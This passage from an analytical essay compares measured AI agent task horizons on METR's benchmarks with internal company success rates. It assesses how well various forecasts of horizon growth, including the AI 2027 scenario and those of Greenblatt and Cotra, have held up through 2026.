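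Success rates also depend on which tasks people delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise success rates even if the models hadn't improved. But people may also hand over harder work as agents improve, and then success at a given length would rise more slowly than ability. In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who gave it at least one task of more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

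Success also varies widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running finished models. If a fifth of all requests shifted from writing this code to monitoring training runs, the overall success rate would rise by 11 points, about half the rise in each band since March.

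Measures of activity rose much faster. The median researcher used just over $600 worth of agent computing a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October, at OpenAI's list prices. That fourfold rise partly reflects a move to more expensive models, and it is weak evidence of growth in the length of tasks agents can finish.

### Naam's case against the curve

The writer Ramez Naam thinks internal records like these show that METR's curve greatly overstates both what agents can do and how fast they improve. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to compare horizons at 80% success. For the same models, horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on September 1, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon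 and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, and real work is messier. METR conceded much of this in its January 2026 note on the measure's limitations. It wrote that all its tasks are self-contained and none involves going back and forth with a person, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration.

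Naam answers three objections from critics, which affect the level and the growth rate differently. One is that Epoch's Capabilities Index may not be the ideal measure. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is converted from scores on that index, not measured by METR, and it looks too high. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Even if that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach only about eight hours by September, which is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes rather than 133 times. METR did report 27 hours in November, but that was a 50% horizon.

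Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which compares OpenAI's agents with the best model from any company, but not the 33-fold gap, which compares the same models.

The third objection is that some of the tasks people delegate are impossible, perhaps because the request leaves out something essential. Impossible tasks shorten the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length are impossible. An agent then needs to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.84, the slope that METR's models share, this makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.5 times shorter. METR removes broken tasks from its set, but no one screens a researcher's requests this way.

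Differences in the human time estimates also widen the gap. OpenAI's estimates seem likely to assume someone who knows the project, since its researchers would otherwise do the work themselves. If they do, the 5- to 18-fold difference between the times of METR's contractors and its own staff would shrink a 33-fold gap to roughly two- to sevenfold, before any allowance for impossible tasks. The gap mostly reflects differences in what each measure counts as an hour of work, though Naam is right that a METR horizon of several hours doesn't mean agents can reliably do several hours of a researcher's work.

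The claim about growth is harder to dismiss, because neither a fixed share of impossible tasks nor a fixed difference in human speed would slow growth. But over only four months, a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown 2.2-fold, and a modest change in what people delegate could hide that. The choice of 80% also matters a lot. In the March and October figures, the same company's agents were on a path only somewhat slower than METR's at 50% success.

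### Work that depends on judgment

Neither METR nor OpenAI has a growth rate for research judgment, so a jump in it could fail to show up in any of the curves discussed so far. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that models' weak results on METR's open-ended judgment tasks were unsurprising, according to Newsroom America. Researchers interviewed at OpenAI also complained about agents' judgment, although one had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

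### A faster pace at Anthropic

The strongest sign of a change in slope during 2026 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which had access to confidential company data, found that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined benchmark tasks were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025, so the comparison is with the fast growth since 2024, not the slow growth before it. METR thought that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase.

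The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and the company's data can also be consistent with a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and expected a substantial jump when Anthropic moved from its Opus models to the larger Mythos family. A jump alone didn't fit the data, but a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fit quite well. On that reading, part of METR's 1.9 comes from a one-time jump due to the larger model, and the lasting acceleration is smaller. That acceleration would still shorten a four-month doubling time to about two and a half months if it applied to task horizons.

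Epoch's public index does not show the same change. The new trend in METR's chart is about 29 points a year, roughly twice the steady rate at which the record on Epoch's index has risen. Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors for part of that time, which would let it improve faster than the frontier. METR's data also included models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

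## Forecasts made in advance and how they fared

A dated forecast is a harder test of a trend than a curve fitted afterwards, because nobody can adjust it once the results are in. If horizons grow smoothly, forecasts that extend the trend should miss by about as much as the usual scatter around it, a factor of about 1.6, with some too high and others too low. The seven-month doubling trend failed this test badly. Forecasts that assumed a doubling every four to six months did well, and most of those that expected much faster growth were too high.

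### Two lines from March 2025

The first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, at about 50 minutes. Forecasters could extrapolate from that figure using a doubling time of seven months, the trend since 2019, or four months, the trend since 2024. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* (2025) extended both trends towards 2030 and described the exercise as irresponsible.

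The table extends both lines from a horizon of 50 minutes on the day Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Horizons are in hours, and the last two columns show the measured horizon divided by each line's value.

| Record | Seven-month line | Four-month line | Measured | Ratio to seven-month line | Ratio to four-month line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, Apr 2025 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 (TH1) | 1.6 | 1.4 |
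| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 (TH1) | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.8 (TH1) | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 12 (TH1.1) | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Apr 2026 | 3.1 | 8.5 | at least 16 (TH1.1) | at least 5.1 | at least 1.9 |
| Best public result, Nov 2026 | 6.6 | 31 | 27 (TH2) | 4.1 | 0.9 |

By late 2025 the four-month line was only twice as high as the seven-month line, and the measured horizon was slightly above the four-month line. A year later the two lines were almost a factor of five apart. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported is close to the four-month line and four times the seven-month line. The rise from 50 minutes to 27 hours is five doublings in 21 months, or one every 4.2 months. Starting both lines at 60 minutes, METR's later estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on TH1.1, would raise them by a fifth and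 leave the comparison much the same.

METR's published interval for the long-run doubling time did not cover this outcome. Even its fast end, 166 days, implies a time horizon of only 12 hours in November 2026. Kwa and colleagues had said that most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and doubts about real-world tasks, which the interval leaves out.

The four-month line did well partly because its doubling time was rounded down. Kwa and colleagues estimated 143 days, or 4.7 months, for 2024, which gives 18 hours for November 2026 instead of 31. They also had a faster rate, a doubling about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes from open-source projects, but they distrusted it because the benchmark's time estimates seemed too short for the easiest fixes. Applied to the 50-minute horizon, that rate would have predicted 12 hours for November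 2025, but METR measured 4.8.

Kwa and colleagues also forecast when AI would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. The long-run trend gave an 80% interval of about mid-2028 to mid-2030, and the faster trend put half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026. Late 2026 now looks too early, because the horizon needs another 2.6 doublings from 27 hours, which would take until September 2027 at 3.6 months each. Even if the doubling time immediately returned to seven months, the horizon would reach one month by about June 2028, at the early edge of the long-run forecast.

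### The eight hours that GPT-5 did not reach

Some people expected progress in 2025 to be much faster than either line implied. Early that year, Greenblatt found the case for very rapid progress reasonably compelling because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and finishing larger training runs. Progress that fast could have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, less than a third of that.

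Claude Opus 4.6 reached the eight-hour horizon six months later. If METR's noise-adjusted estimate of 7.6 hours for Opus 4.6 is right, Claude Mythos Preview was the first to reach it, eight months later. Greenblatt's forecast for GPT-5 was much closer. According to a comment in tdko's thread, Greenblatt had expected 15 minutes less than twice o3's horizon, or about 2 hours 49 minutes.

After GPT-5, Greenblatt noted that the 2025 data fitted a one-time bump at o3 followed by growth near the historical rate. The horizon had risen from 92 minutes for o3 to 137 for GPT-5 in less than four months, a doubling time of 197 days. Both models were at about 1.6 times the trend line for a seven-month doubling time, and if Greenblatt's description was right, later models should have stayed near that level. Three months later, Opus 4.5 was at 2.4 times the trend line.

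The revised tasks make it doubtful, even for the summer of 2025, that the faster growth was only a temporary bump. On TH1.1, METR put o3's horizon at 121 minutes and GPT-5's at 214, which implies a doubling time of 137 days. The return to a slower pace in the earlier measurements was partly due to the old task set.

Greenblatt's own forecast for the next two years was a doubling about every 170 days. Starting from GPT-5's original horizon of 137 minutes, that gives 15.5 hours for November 2026, well short of the measured 27 hours. Starting from the 214 minutes in METR's revised estimates (TH1.1), it gives 24 hours, which is nearly right. Greenblatt had asked readers to imagine longer tasks drawn from roughly the same distribution, but METR's revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, which accounts for the difference between the two results.

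The forecast also predicted a two-week horizon, about 80 working hours, around the start of 2028. Starting from 27 hours, the frontier would reach that length in spring 2027 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, or in autumn 2027 if it doubled every seven months.

### Four guesses about the end of 2026

In late 2025, when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max held the record, a METR employee informally polled colleagues about the 50% horizon at the end of 2026. On average, 12 respondents gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours, and 10 gave a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Interpolating between those figures puts the median at about 22 hours. One reader found this surprisingly high, since it required almost three doublings in 13 months and the most recent records suggested a doubling only every seven months. The staff also gave a chance of around 40% that the question would have no clear answer,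 because METR might not build enough long tasks in time.

Cotra made a similar forecast on January 14, 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th of around 40. Opus 4.5 then had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra chose a higher median because recent growth might be faster than that trend. Reaching 40 hours would have required a doubling every 4.3 months, which is close to the rate METR published two weeks later as its estimate for releases since 2023.

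Seven weeks after making the forecast, Cotra called it "much too conservative". Opus 4.6 had come out, and its horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a very wide uncertainty interval. Cotra also pointed to agents that had written a C compiler or ported a large game, precisely specified work that would take people weeks or months. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

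The next table compares these forecasts with the two lines from March 2025 and with Greenblatt's rate extended to December 31, 2026. The TH1.1 column shows each forecast multiplied by the change in METR's estimate for the model the forecast started from.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Made in | Hours, as made | Hours, TH1.1 scale | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month line | Mar 2025 | 7.5 | 9 | 7 |
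| Four-month line | Mar 2025 | 39 | 47 | 4 |
| Greenblatt's rate | Aug 2025 | 18 | 28 | 5.6 |
| METR staff (median) | late 2025 | 22 | 30 | 4.6 |
| Cotra | Jan 2026 | 24 | 27 | 5.7 |
| Cotra, revised | Mar 2026 | over 100 | over 100 | under 3.5 |

The horizon was 27 hours in November. If a new record appears by December 31 and growth continues at 3.6 months per doubling, the record will be about 35 hours. On the TH1.1 scale, Greenblatt's rate, the staff median and Cotra's January forecast are all within about 30% of either figure, which is less than the usual scatter of single releases. The people who made these forecasts expected growth between the two lines.

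Cotra's January forecast has so far done better than the March revision. With a horizon of 27 hours, the best agents still fail almost half of 24-hour tasks. But the change of task set makes this comparison doubtful. Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours on TH1.1 in April. If the longest horizon had doubled every 4.3 months from there, it would have passed 50 hours by November, about twice what METR measured on TH2. Either the spring result was too high, growth slowed, or the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks that take humans the same time. If the new tasks are harder, the horizon on the old scale could be well above 50 hours by the end of the year, and the March revision would then be too high by less than a factor of two.

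Cotra was also cautious about horizons of several weeks because a project of a month or more can usually be split into smaller pieces, while a one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide among several people. If a group of agents could manage those pieces, an 80-hour horizon might be enough for much longer projects. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because planning the division well takes time and an understanding of the whole project. To the extent that it does work, forecasts of the horizon are less useful for predicting what agents can finish.

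### AI 2027's faster path

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its authors expected time horizons to grow superexponentially, though the scenario did not rest mainly on METR's chart. In the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, they called a straight line "a great place for a forecast to start". Their published graph included an upward-curving line that reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025.

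GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The commenter tdko called this strong evidence against the superexponential model and did not see how another model that year could improve on it eightfold. Reaching four hours by the end of the year would have taken a doubling about every six and a half weeks. Another commenter pointed out that AI 2027 had forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, when the best actual score was about 75%.

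Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, agreed that progress seemed slower than in the scenario. He explained that the line on the graph was a simplified version of the group's forecasting model, apologised for that, and accepted that people could reasonably judge the group by it. He argued that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the original model's central superexponential path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. This is a weaker test than the one the graph had failed, because Lifland had selected paths from the model that reached that milestone in 2027, and readers had not seen them beforehand.

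The critics were right about the end of 2025. The published line forecast an 80% horizon of four hours for December, more than four times the best actual result, GPT-5.2's 55 minutes. Mythos Preview was still short of four hours the following April, at 3.1 hours. The error is much smaller when measured as a delay. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model released about six weeks after Mythos Preview would have reached four hours, roughly five months later than forecast.

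In a broader comparison, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also found the scenario too fast. They estimated that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they raised this preliminary figure to about 75%. If progress continued at 65%, the scenario's takeoff (the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence) would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, counting from April 2025, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Before allowing for AI's help with research, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the takeoff further.

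Naam found a larger gap in late 2026. At 80% success, the original scenario's horizons were 111 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times Google's. Horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times the internal ones, so the scenario's horizons were only about three times the benchmark-based ones.

#### What the authors think now

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) have since cut their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. They cited the steeper trend in TH1.1, which includes METR's new tasks, as well as new models that had continued the fast growth since 2024 and further analysis of the existing data. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

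Part of that change came from a lower threshold, not from the trend. Kokotajlo had assumed that such an AI would need an 80% horizon of three years, but lowered this to one year because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. At four months per doubling, this alone brings the date forward by about six months.

By August the group preferred to forecast by extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, rather than time horizons, and it also used revenue. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be. They added that people disagreed so strongly about superexponential growth that their predictions differed vastly.

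In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that one part of the AI 2027 scenario, the speed-up in AI progress due to AI itself, was arriving five months early. They took METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and attributed about 80% of the increase to AI, which gave an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

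The two verdicts are compatible. AI 2027 was too optimistic about task horizons at the end of 2025, and may have been too cautious about how soon AI would speed up research. But the second verdict depends on one company's mostly confidential data, and METR would not have been surprised if the total speed-up there were anywhere from 1.3 to three times. It also doesn't change the fact that the horizon forecast failed on measurements made under much the same rules.

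### Why repeated errors in one direction matter

The direction and growth of the errors can help separate a changed slope from a jump. Suppose a forecaster expects a doubling every D months and the true figure is d. After m months, the measured horizon exceeds the forecast by a factor of

2^(m/d − m/D)

If a forecast assumes that task horizons double every seven months but they actually double every 4.2 months, they will be 1.8 times the forecast after nine months and four times the forecast after 21. Measured horizons were 2.4 and 4.1 times the seven-month forecast at those points. If the cause had been a one-time jump or a single lucky result, the ratio would not have kept growing.

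The last three misses, by factors of 4.7, at least 5.1 and 4.1, look more like a constant factor than a growing one. But if we apply METR's suggested 30% cut for noise to Mythos Preview and use the adjusted 7.6 hours for Opus 4.6, the misses from Opus 4.5 onwards grow steadily, from 2.4 to 3.0, 3.6 and 4.1. The change to TH2 makes the last figure uncertain either way. The evidence from 2025 is clearer, because on TH1.1 the seven-month line, restarted at 60 minutes, was too low by a factor of 1.7 for o3, 2.1 for GPT-5, 2.2 for Opus 4.5 and 2.6 for GPT-5.2.

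If each result were equally likely to be above or below its forecast, independently of the others, the chance of all six being above would be one in 64. The misses aren't independent, because every forecast on the line starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If METR had underestimated that model, all the later results would be above their forecasts. But that error would make the misses equally large, so it could not explain why they grew during 2025.

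Sceptics who expected growth to fade also underestimated it. In July 2025, a commenter in tdko's thread expected models to fall below even the slower trend before they could do tasks of eight to 16 hours. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview reached that range with horizons several times what the slower trend predicted. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, an essay attacking forecasts of very rapid progress, now carries a 2026 note from its author: "It looks like I was wrong!" *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which could still happen.

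The four-month line's misses, by contrast, were 1.4, 1.1, 1.2, 2.0, at least 1.9 and 0.9, without the steady rise that strong superexponential growth should have produced. In August 2025, Greenblatt gave a 10–15% chance, and Kokotajlo about 35%, that superexponential growth would make doublings average 85 days, rather than 170, before the 80% horizon reached one month. From GPT-5 to the 27-hour result, doublings averaged 132 days from the TH1 starting point and 161 from the TH1.1 one, but the question remains open until the 80% horizon reaches one month.

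A good forecasting record on METR's chart does not guarantee accurate forecasts for other measures. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra exceeded the forecast for horizons without written reasoning more than a year early.
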